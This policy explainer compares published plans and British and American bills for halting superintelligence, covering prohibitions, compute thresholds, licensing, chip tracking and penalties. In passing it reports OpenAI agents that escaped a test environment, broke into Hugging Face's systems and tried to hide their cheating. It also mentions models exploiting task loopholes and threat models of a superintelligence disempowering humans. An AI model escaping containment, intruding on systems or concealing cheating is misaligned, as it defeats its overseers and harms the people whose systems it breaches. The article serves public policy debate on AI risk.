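# National first-phase measures in plans to halt superintelligence

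## What is a national first-phase measure?

A national first-phase measure is a step that advocates of a halt to superintelligence want a country to take in its own law before any treaty on superintelligence exists. Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means an AI system that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several organisations have published halt plans, which propose to stop anyone from developing it, usually in phases that run from national law to an international agreement. Most of the national measures are of four kinds: a prohibition on superintelligence, licences for the largest training runs, a register of computing power, and a ban on AI systems that improve AI.

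By September 2026, lawmakers in two countries had taken up the idea. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill came after OpenAI disclosed that summer that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban and a moratorium on development until the country has safety rules. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked both bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

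Neither bill is close to becoming law. More than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel, but the government does not think a ban is the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading is due on 13 November 2026, and bills from individual members rarely pass (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

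### Why some researchers want superintelligence stopped

The case for a halt rests mostly on the difficulty of controlling AI systems. Engineers build a modern AI system by running an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, the model's weights, and the system's behaviour emerges from them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody can therefore adjust the weights by hand to give a system a chosen goal, or be certain how it will act in a situation unlike its training. As evidence, they cite smaller failures that developers have not managed to fix. Users can still coax models into output that the developer tries to prevent, and models exploit loopholes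 in the tasks they receive.

Scher and colleagues expect harder versions of the same problem to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. A superintelligence with goals that its makers did not intend might disempower humans to stop them from building a rival system, or might cause human extinction as a side effect of something else. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation could build the next, which they think might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years.

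Experts disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, put the probability of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

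These figures are judgements, and averaging them would be a mistake because they do not all concern the same event. A civilisation-scale catastrophe need not mean extinction, and some forecasts cover the next decade while others assume the technology has arrived. Scher and colleagues do not rely on the high end of the range. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, since societies routinely take stringent precautions, in nuclear power for example, against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who accepts the 10% can still reject the conclusion by doubting that a halt would lower the risk, or by giving more weight to its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would forgo beneficial uses of AI, give up the American lead in the technology and open some paths to authoritarian abuse.

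### Compute, and why governments can see it

Plans to halt superintelligence rely heavily on the fact that the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Developers use compute to train models and to run them. During training, computers process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's weights until it performs well. During inference, when the finished model is running, computers apply those weights to a user's request. A single request uses very little compute compared with the training run, though millions of requests add up. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes thousands of specialised chips working together.

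The unit for measuring a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The total number of FLOP measures the size of the run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the machines. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, gives figures that show how the two connect. In *How to not build AGI*, he puts the speed of a cluster of about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips very roughly at 10^18 FLOP/s. If the cluster runs for 10^7 seconds, which is a little under four months, it performs

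10^18 FLOP/s × 10^7 s = 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a law obliges a developer to report a training run, obtain a licence for it or abandon it. Proposals differ on where to set the threshold. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP, whereas Aguirre's starting cap is 10^27, a thousand times higher. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the first limit and below the second. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale a run becomes dangerous.

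Governments can find large training runs because chips, electricity and buildings all leave traces. Very few firms can make the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the leading chips. Andrea Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) compares the power consumption of the largest AI data centres to that of small cities and notes that satellites can photograph them. Miotti founded ControlAI and has an interest in showing that a ban is enforceable, but there is other evidence for the satellite claim. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one such site in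 the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or serving an old one, so Scher and colleagues begin their scheme for monitoring chips by distinguishing the two uses. Compute is also an imperfect proxy for ability. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for frontier models, the requirement would fall by a factor of 2.5^5, or about 98, in five years, and a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take roughly 10^25. Aguirre accepts that a fixed limit would not stay useful for long in that case. Developers can also improve an existing model's answers by using more compute when they run it, which a threshold on training does not limit.

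### A halt in three phases

The best-known phased plan is ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024). It numbers its phases from zero, so its first phase, which covers national measures, is Phase 0.

- Phase 0, which they call Safety, consists of institutions, laws and policies that countries should adopt immediately. Its aim is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
- Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo the national rules.
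- Phase 2, Flourishing, turns to beneficial use. Scientists would develop a theory of intelligence and ways to measure it, and would use them to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

Miotti explained the reasoning in an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He calls the 20 years a forcing function because planners working to a definite number have to check whether their measures, taken together, would hold for that long. He also thought building institutions and a new science might well take most of two decades. He described two international bodies for Phase 1. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor compute and check national licensing, and a joint laboratory would share its safe results with member countries. ControlAI does not want to end AI development altogether,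 and Miotti expected a great deal of labour to be automated during the 20 years even without superintelligence.

ControlAI's central claim for Phase 0 is that its measures, if governments execute them correctly, should prevent *anyone* from developing superintelligence for 20 years. A law in one country cannot do that, so although the measures are national in legal form, the claim makes sense only if every country that could host the work adopts them. On the podcast, Miotti did speak of safety policies "at a national level in all major AI players".

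### Why national law comes first, and the objection

*The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's guide for campaigners, argues that countries must ultimately agree to enforce international rules, and that for this to happen some must lead by adopting the measures domestically and then building consensus and pressure for a treaty. Each country that commits, it argues, makes a worldwide restriction more likely. Starting at home is also practical, because a legislature can act without waiting for a foreign government and campaigners can reach their own lawmakers. ControlAI reports that more than 20 British parliamentarians supported its campaign within three months. This is evidence that lawmakers will sign a statement, but weak evidence of whether foreign governments respond to another country's law.

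Aguirre takes the contrary view in one sentence of *Keep the Future Human* (current version March 2025), the essay that includes his chapter. He divides AI policy into matters that individual countries can manage and matters that need international agreement. He puts bans on kinds of development in the second group, because developers can usually avoid one country's ban by moving their work to another. On this view, one country's ban on training superintelligence would drive companies abroad without removing the danger.

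Miotti and Aguirre agree that a national law is not enough. The Turkish news site Mynet, in *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, quotes Miotti as saying that a national law does not solve the problem of development elsewhere, and that only agreements between countries can. Aguirre writes that at least the United States and China must each decide independently not to build superintelligence before an agreement can assure them that the other is not cheating. He adds in a footnote that he would endorse *A Narrow Path*, although he thinks it would take more political will than his own proposal. ControlAI treats a national law as a way of producing an agreement, whereas Aguirre thinks a prohibition cannot work without one. Neither the plan nor the essay includes an estimate of how much development would move abroad.

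### The four measures

A prohibition makes it unlawful to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. Licensing requires developers to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model above a set size or ability. A compute register is an official record of who holds or rents large amounts of AI computing power, and for what purpose. A ban on recursive self-improvement forbids developers from having AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little human direction.

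A prohibition needs the other three measures because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. On the podcast, Miotti stressed that no science exists for measuring how close a system is to superintelligence. A developer could therefore break the prohibition without knowing it, and prosecution afterwards would come too late. Licences and registers apply to things officials can check beforehand, such as the size of a training run or the number of chips in a building. The ban on self-improvement protects the other measures. Miotti argued that if AI systems can improve AI systems at machine speed, they will soon outgrow any limits a government has set.

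### National halts, voluntary pauses and treaties

A halt in one country's law is easy to confuse with a company's promise to stop or an agreement between states.

A voluntary pause depends on the company keeping its word. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compares the published policies of a dozen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It finds commitments to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company has protections in place. But the company decides when that condition is met, and it can rewrite the policy. In July 2026, the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, and that no outside standard prevented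 this. ARI was arguing for federal legislation, but the incentive it describes is easy to understand, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that do not.

A national halt removes that problem inside one country, because the law binds every developer there at once and courts can punish a breach. Foreign competitors can still continue their work, and the legislature can repeal the law without breaking a promise to anyone abroad.

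A treaty binds states to one another. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, begins with an article requiring each party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders. A national halt requires the same thing. But the draft also commits each party to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against such development in countries that stay outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues add inspections and chip tracking so that the United States and China, which do not trust each other, could each verify the other's compliance.

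Real proposals can mix these types. In *Example implementation of a gate closure*, an appendix to his essay, Aguirre imagines the American executive asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, while warning other governments that it may lift the pause if they do not take similar steps. The pause would begin as a request, with oversight and licensing to follow. It would also apply outside American territory, since Aguirre addresses it to companies that do business in the United States or use chips manufactured there.

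## What do the published halt plans ask a country to do first?

The published halt plans would eventually forbid many of the same things, but they differ in their first step. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* starts with national law, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* with a pause by the United States. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement starts with a treaty led by the United States and China. So does Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. PauseAI, a protest movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a treaty but also wants individual countries to pause now, above all the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

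Two bills would turn some of these ideas into law. Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain covers superintelligence and its precursors, which are resources, skills or research goals that bring it closer. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. The trade news site Forkast reported that it had no bill number, committee referral or list of cosponsors at that point.

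### Who would act

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written for no particular country, ControlAI mainly proposes that each country turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator with the power to license developers, set safety standards and shut down models. Britain and the United States already had such institutes, which study advanced models, and governments committed at a 2024 summit to building more. However, on 1 and 2 September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles that, according to Forkast, advise governments against creating new regulators specifically for AI.

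Under Aguirre's plan, the US executive branch would first request a pause, then issue binding rules within about a year through an executive order or an existing agency.

It is doubtful that a president could do this without Congress. A reader raised the same objection to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for slowing American companies published after Plan A. The group thought the government could require companies to slow down today, with almost no preparation. The reader replied that no statute mentions frontier training runs or limits on what a model may do. A president would probably have to use emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, whose purpose is to make factories produce more in wartime. The Supreme Court read the emergency powers narrowly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, holding by six votes to three that they do not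 authorise peacetime tariffs. The reader estimated that an agency would take 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and that it would take four to six years to get from a new bill to an enforceable rule. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither comment is a legal authority, but if the estimate for rule-making is roughly right, Aguirre's one-year schedule depends on an emergency or on companies cooperating.

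The plans that start with a treaty give the first step to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues would have the two countries form an executive council, which would govern the agreement and could later admit other powerful states. They expect most other countries to follow, with sanctions for those that are reluctant. In Plan A, an American president proposes a joint system of regulation to China, and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in exchange for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Plan A therefore gives a country such as Britain no first step except to encourage Washington and Beijing.

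### What they would forbid

ControlAI's regulator would enforce four prohibitions, which match the safety conditions in *A Narrow Path*:

- **Superintelligence.** AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- **Unbounded AI.** Developers may not build or deploy a system without a safety case, a robust argument that it will not use the capabilities that worry the regulator.
- **Breakout.** Systems must not be able to escape the environment in which they run, or reach outside networks in ways the regulator considers unsafe.
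- **AIs improving AIs.** Systems should not improve or develop other AI systems.

These prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. The regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges against it. The blogger starship006 (2024) appreciates the effort behind the plan but thinks the conditions are costly and the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular.

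The rule on unbounded AI may be the most disruptive of the four. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can be certain how a modern model will act, a strict regulator could reject the safety cases for most of today's frontier models, and the rule would stop far more than superintelligence. If a lenient regulator accepted ordinary testing as proof, the rule would change little. The brief's effect on existing products depends heavily on how robust a safety argument it requires.

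Alongside his cap on training, Aguirre would forbid anyone to run a model faster than 10^20 FLOP/s until an international agreement lifts the limits. For systems below the cap, he would rely at first on liability, because he expects full regulation to take longer than the pace of AI allows. Developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human add personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases.

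A company could escape strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build the most dangerous kind of system. Unlike regulation, strict liability needs no detailed standards before it takes effect, and one country can adopt it alone. Its weakness is that lawsuits come only after the harm. A company that doubts its system could cause a catastrophe, or expects no court to survive one, has little reason to change course. Aguirre says that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks.

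Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above their limit. They would also ban algorithmic research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems. PauseAI asks for a pause in training the most powerful general models.

Plan A is more permissive. Companies keep training models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that the United States and China raise together. Governments also ban any training practice that a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe, according to the test quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response. The critic objects that this rule only channels the use of force by the strongest states. The AI Futures Project also discusses Plan S, a shutdown under which governments would ban research on better algorithms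 and progress would slow at least tenfold. It too depends on a deal between the United States and China, so it adds no national first step.

The AI Futures Project's ideas for slowing American companies include a proposed rule, quoted by readers of its post, that only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier may conduct or assist AI research. One reader doubted that a regulator could tell when a model's training ends. The group spent "the better part of a week" on these ideas and calls them less polished than Plan A.

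### What they would license or count

ControlAI and Aguirre both use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. ControlAI would require a developer to get a licence before starting a run of that size. The applicant would have to present plans for reducing risk, including a procedure for shutting the system down. Aguirre would only require the company to enter the run in a government database.

ControlAI adds two licences. Cloud providers and data centres would need one if their machines exceed 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 Nvidia H100 chips by Aguirre's rough figure. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need the other, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application does not make the model significantly more capable.

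Aguirre's Keep the Future Human focuses more on the chips themselves. It would require manufacturers that operate in the United States or do business with the US government to build controls into their AI hardware. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running, and the governor would receive data on its activity. The custodian would report the cluster's total computation to the agency that runs the database.

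He also proposes safety tiers based on what a system can do. A developer would register any system strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in all three would need official approval of its safety and security plan before training.

Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Their agreement also obliges governments to find existing chips using customer reports, supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Under Plan A, the United States and China would find existing chips, move them into data centres that both sides audit, and tell chip companies to ship only to licensed customers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, though no government has tried such a search. PauseAI wants an international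 agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs.

### How long the measures would last

ControlAI designed its national measures to last 20 years, and they would stay in force after the international institutions of Phase 1 are set up. Aguirre does not say how long his measures would last, but his American pause may end early if other countries do not take similar steps. Once an agreement exists, an international agency could lower his cap as algorithms improve or raise it if strong safety guarantees appear. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they say might take decades. PauseAI wants its pause to last until developers can build the most powerful systems safely and under democratic control.

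Plan A has the most clearly defined endpoint. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop at systems about as capable as the most gifted humans and use them to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down.

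Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms-control agreements often decay. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might train a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade, and cheaper hardware would meanwhile make secret projects easier.

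These reasons also count against a 20-year plan. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the Plan A team puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the same risk applied to a second decade, the chance of the agreement lasting 20 years intact would be about 27% (0.52 × 0.52). Both figures rest on a judgement about one imagined treaty, and a national law can outlive a treaty, but ControlAI's 20-year plan still needs every relevant country to keep its law.

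### The plans side by side

The table sets out what each plan or bill would do in its first phase.

| Plan or bill | Who acts first | Bans | Licences and registers | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: *A Narrow Path* and country briefs | Any national government, through a new regulator | Superintelligence; AI without a safety case; breakout; AIs improving AIs | Licences for training above 10^25 FLOP, for data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s and for applications | Designed for 20 years; international institutions join the national rules |
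| Keep the Future Human | United States executive | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running above 10^20 FLOP/s | Register of runs above 10^25 FLOP; controls in chips; safety tiers | No fixed term; an international agency later adjusts the cap |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, by treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Approval for runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; chip tracking | Until superintelligence can be safe, possibly decades |
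| PauseAI | All countries by treaty, though single countries may start | Training the most powerful general models | Approval of large runs by an international agency | Until such models are safe and under democratic control |
| AI Futures Project: Plan A | United States and China, by agreement | Models above a shared, rising ceiling; practices widely judged unsafe | Licensed chip customers; audited data centres | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 |
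| AI Futures Project: domestic ideas | United States government | AI research using models less than nine months old (one option) | Rules on how companies allocate compute; audits | Until the rules can expand into international ones |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | British Parliament | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Provisions on precursors | Parliament could repeal it at any time |
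| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | United States Congress | Superintelligence; a moratorium on development | Left to future safety rules | The moratorium ends when safety rules exist |

### Law first or agreement first

ControlAI makes a political case for legislating first, arguing that domestic laws build pressure for a treaty. The case for reaching an international agreement first is mostly strategic. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that was not enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They concede that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so a rival that catches up has not necessarily come close to building it. They argue that the rules need to apply everywhere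 because the danger could come from anywhere. Scher also made this case in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*.

Plan A rests on a similar fear. In the scenario, American analysts insist that if the United States slows down alone, China will continue its research and gain a dangerous advantage. China has a reason to sign because, as Astral Codex Ten explains, an enforced tie would suit a country that is losing the race. Friedman reports that individual authors at the AI Futures Project give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening. He also objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. A plan whose first step is that unlikely gives a government that wants to reduce risk soon little to do in the meantime.

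The AI Futures Project has since moved part of the way towards the other camp. In a post on domestic pacing, the group notes that Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, and suggests that it may be good to start at home. Its main strategic reason is that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have less valuable algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil, meaning to train their own models on the output of those models. If that is right, treating China's progress as independent of America's understates how useful a pause would be. The size of the error depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work, since a pause would hardly slow a developer that can reach the frontier by itself.

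ControlAI is among the strongest advocates of passing national laws first, but it does not want countries to adopt every restriction alone. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a domestic ban on new data centres because building them is not the companies' goal, and a ban would not stop them pursuing superintelligence. It recommends a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country puts itself at a disadvantage by acting alone. In the German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, lawmakers endorse an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. (The text is evidently a template, since it speaks of protecting Germans and then calls on Canada to negotiate.) ControlAI therefore asks British lawmakers for a statute and German ones for negotiations, which is compatible with its belief that national law leads to a treaty.

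The measures differ in how much they depend on other countries. Under Aguirre's plan, once an international agency exists, the custodians of large clusters report both to it and to their home agency. Scher and colleagues rely on domestic police and mandatory reporting to find chips. A country that builds a compute register before a treaty has therefore done work that the treaty would require anyway, at a modest cost to its companies. A cap on training, however, immediately binds domestic developers while their foreign competitors carry on. The fear of falling behind is thus a much better argument against a unilateral cap than against a unilateral register, although the published plans usually present the two as one package.

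## How would a law define and forbid superintelligence?

A national prohibition has to define superintelligence in terms a prosecutor could prove in court. The British bill defines it by the harm a system could do to the state, while the American bill defines it mostly by how the system compares with people.

### The British definition

Section 3 of the British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (May 2026 text), covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or subvert certain authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped to draft the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

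The law firm Pinsent Masons' article *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* gives the definition in the version that Sobel presented on 8 September. The only change is from "capabilities" to "capability", which should not matter because British courts normally read the singular as including the plural.

In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel explained the focus on security. He argued that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", dangerous even to the country that built it, rather than a weapon a country could wield.

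Under this approach, a prosecutor would not have to measure intelligence. A system need only be capable of the damage, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that the system had behaved well so far. But the definition fits some systems that few people would call superintelligent. A program that could disable Britain's air defences and do nothing else would seem to qualify. The definition might also exclude a system that outperforms every human scientist, if its developer persuaded a court that the police or the army could still stop it.

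Sobel has also proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a separate cybersecurity bill, which would let ministers order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system would apparently have to meet all three conditions, so this definition seems narrower than the one in the superintelligence bill. If Parliament passed both, Britain would have two legal definitions of superintelligence.

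### The American definition

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. The definition in their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, but the later release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, has only "exceeds". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that the introduced text covers systems that beat human performance.

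| Version | Comparison with humans | Ability to cause catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or is easy to modify so that it does | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Release, 23 September | Exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
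| Introduced text, according to Stan | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

A system needs to meet only one of the two tests. The earlier wording included "match", which would have permanently banned AI that is merely as capable as people. Under the later wording, which removes "match", such a system could be legal if it met the government's safety rules. The later release also no longer mentions systems that are easy to modify, so a company could argue that its model doesn't meet the definition as sold, even if a customer could make it do so with a little extra training.

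The sponsors' summaries do not specify whether "human" means an average adult or an expert, or how to divide mental work into domains and count them. A model might beat most adults at law, medicine and programming but lose to specialists in all three. A judge would need either a more detailed definition or expert witnesses to settle such a case.

### Precursors

Both bills also cover abilities that fall short of superintelligence. The British draft calls these precursors, and it has three kinds. Resources are measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary would have to list compute among them and keep a register of its main suppliers. Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build, starting with automated AI research. Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four:

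- **Cyberattack.** The system can gain unauthorised access to computer systems or networks.
- **Manipulation.** The system can persuade or deceive people into acts that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public. Changing someone's opinion does not count, because the draft excludes conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression.
- **Acquiring money.** The system can obtain enough funds or credit to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
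- **Dangerous technology.** The system can design, produce or procure high-risk technology, such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or robots that can physically harm people.

In each case, the system must be able to act independently. It meets this condition if people play only a nominal part, or only supply resources and carry out its instructions. The Home Secretary could add further skills with Parliament's approval.

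Accounts of the American bill differ on how it treats precursors to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan, however, reports that the bill's official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign.

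Current models can already deceive people. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. A literal ban on systems that can deceive would therefore make some existing models illegal at once. If the law treated deception only as a warning sign, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence could decide what to do about each model.

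### What the British bill makes a crime

The British draft would make it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. Facilitating includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's ability.

This makes the offence much broader than its name suggests. A security company that trains an AI agent to break into networks so that clients can find their weak points would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, even if the agent were nowhere near superintelligence. Under the draft, the company could not defend itself by showing that it meant to do good, followed a voluntary safety code or did the work as part of other research.

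A developer can also commit the offence through recklessness. The prosecutor would have to prove that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development, and that the developer either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

Two provisions make recklessness easier to prove:

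- If the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial.
- The Home Secretary must set precautions for developers, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Breaking these rules is enough to establish recklessness if the breach is connected to the risk and no evidence points the other way.

The draft allows for contrary evidence only in the rule on precautions. Read strictly, it would not let a developer rebut the presumption of risk by showing that its model was far from superintelligence. A court might allow this anyway, since a presumption that cannot be rebutted would be hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial.

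When judging recklessness, the court must consider any extra precautions the developer took, but it may not give credit for measures meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. A company's research on controlling a superintelligence would therefore not count in its favour.

Deploying or operating a superintelligence would be an offence only if done intentionally. The development and deployment offences would bind the Crown, so the armed forces and intelligence services could not legally run a secret programme. The law would apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, including projects that do a substantial part of their technical or organisational work there. People who take part in someone else's offence would also be guilty, unless they can show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable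 steps to avoid it. The Home Secretary would have to create a scheme that encourages developers to report accidental results without fear of being charged.

### Penalties

Under the British draft, an individual who develops, deploys or operates a superintelligence faces a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined up to £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million for each day the offence continued.

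A court that convicts a developer must also order the forfeiture of relevant items used in the work, including model weights, training data, software and computing hardware. It must then order their destruction unless someone needs them as evidence. Since the draft does not limit forfeiture to the offender's own property, the government could in principle seize chips that a convicted developer had rented.

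Breaking the Home Secretary's precautions is a separate offence with its own fines. The offence is in section 13(9), but the May draft attaches the fines to section 13(7), which covers ministerial reviews. Parliament would need to correct the reference.

The American bill is more lenient to individuals and harsher to companies. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution, loss of the company's charter and a permanent end to its business. Both penalties would also apply to attempts to get around the temporary pause on advanced AI. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

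### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, is a useful test case because it is among the most capable models available. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its safety policy.

Suppose the British bill were in force and OpenAI trained and ran Astra in Britain. To convict the company of operating a superintelligence, a prosecutor would have to prove that Astra could neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police, that it could cause serious damage to national security as a result, and that OpenAI intentionally operated such a system. Evidence that Astra can break into computers would not prove that the authorities could not respond. The House of Lords Library has reported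 that experts agree AI systems cannot currently undermine human control, although some show rudimentary versions of the necessary abilities. On that evidence, the charge would probably fail.

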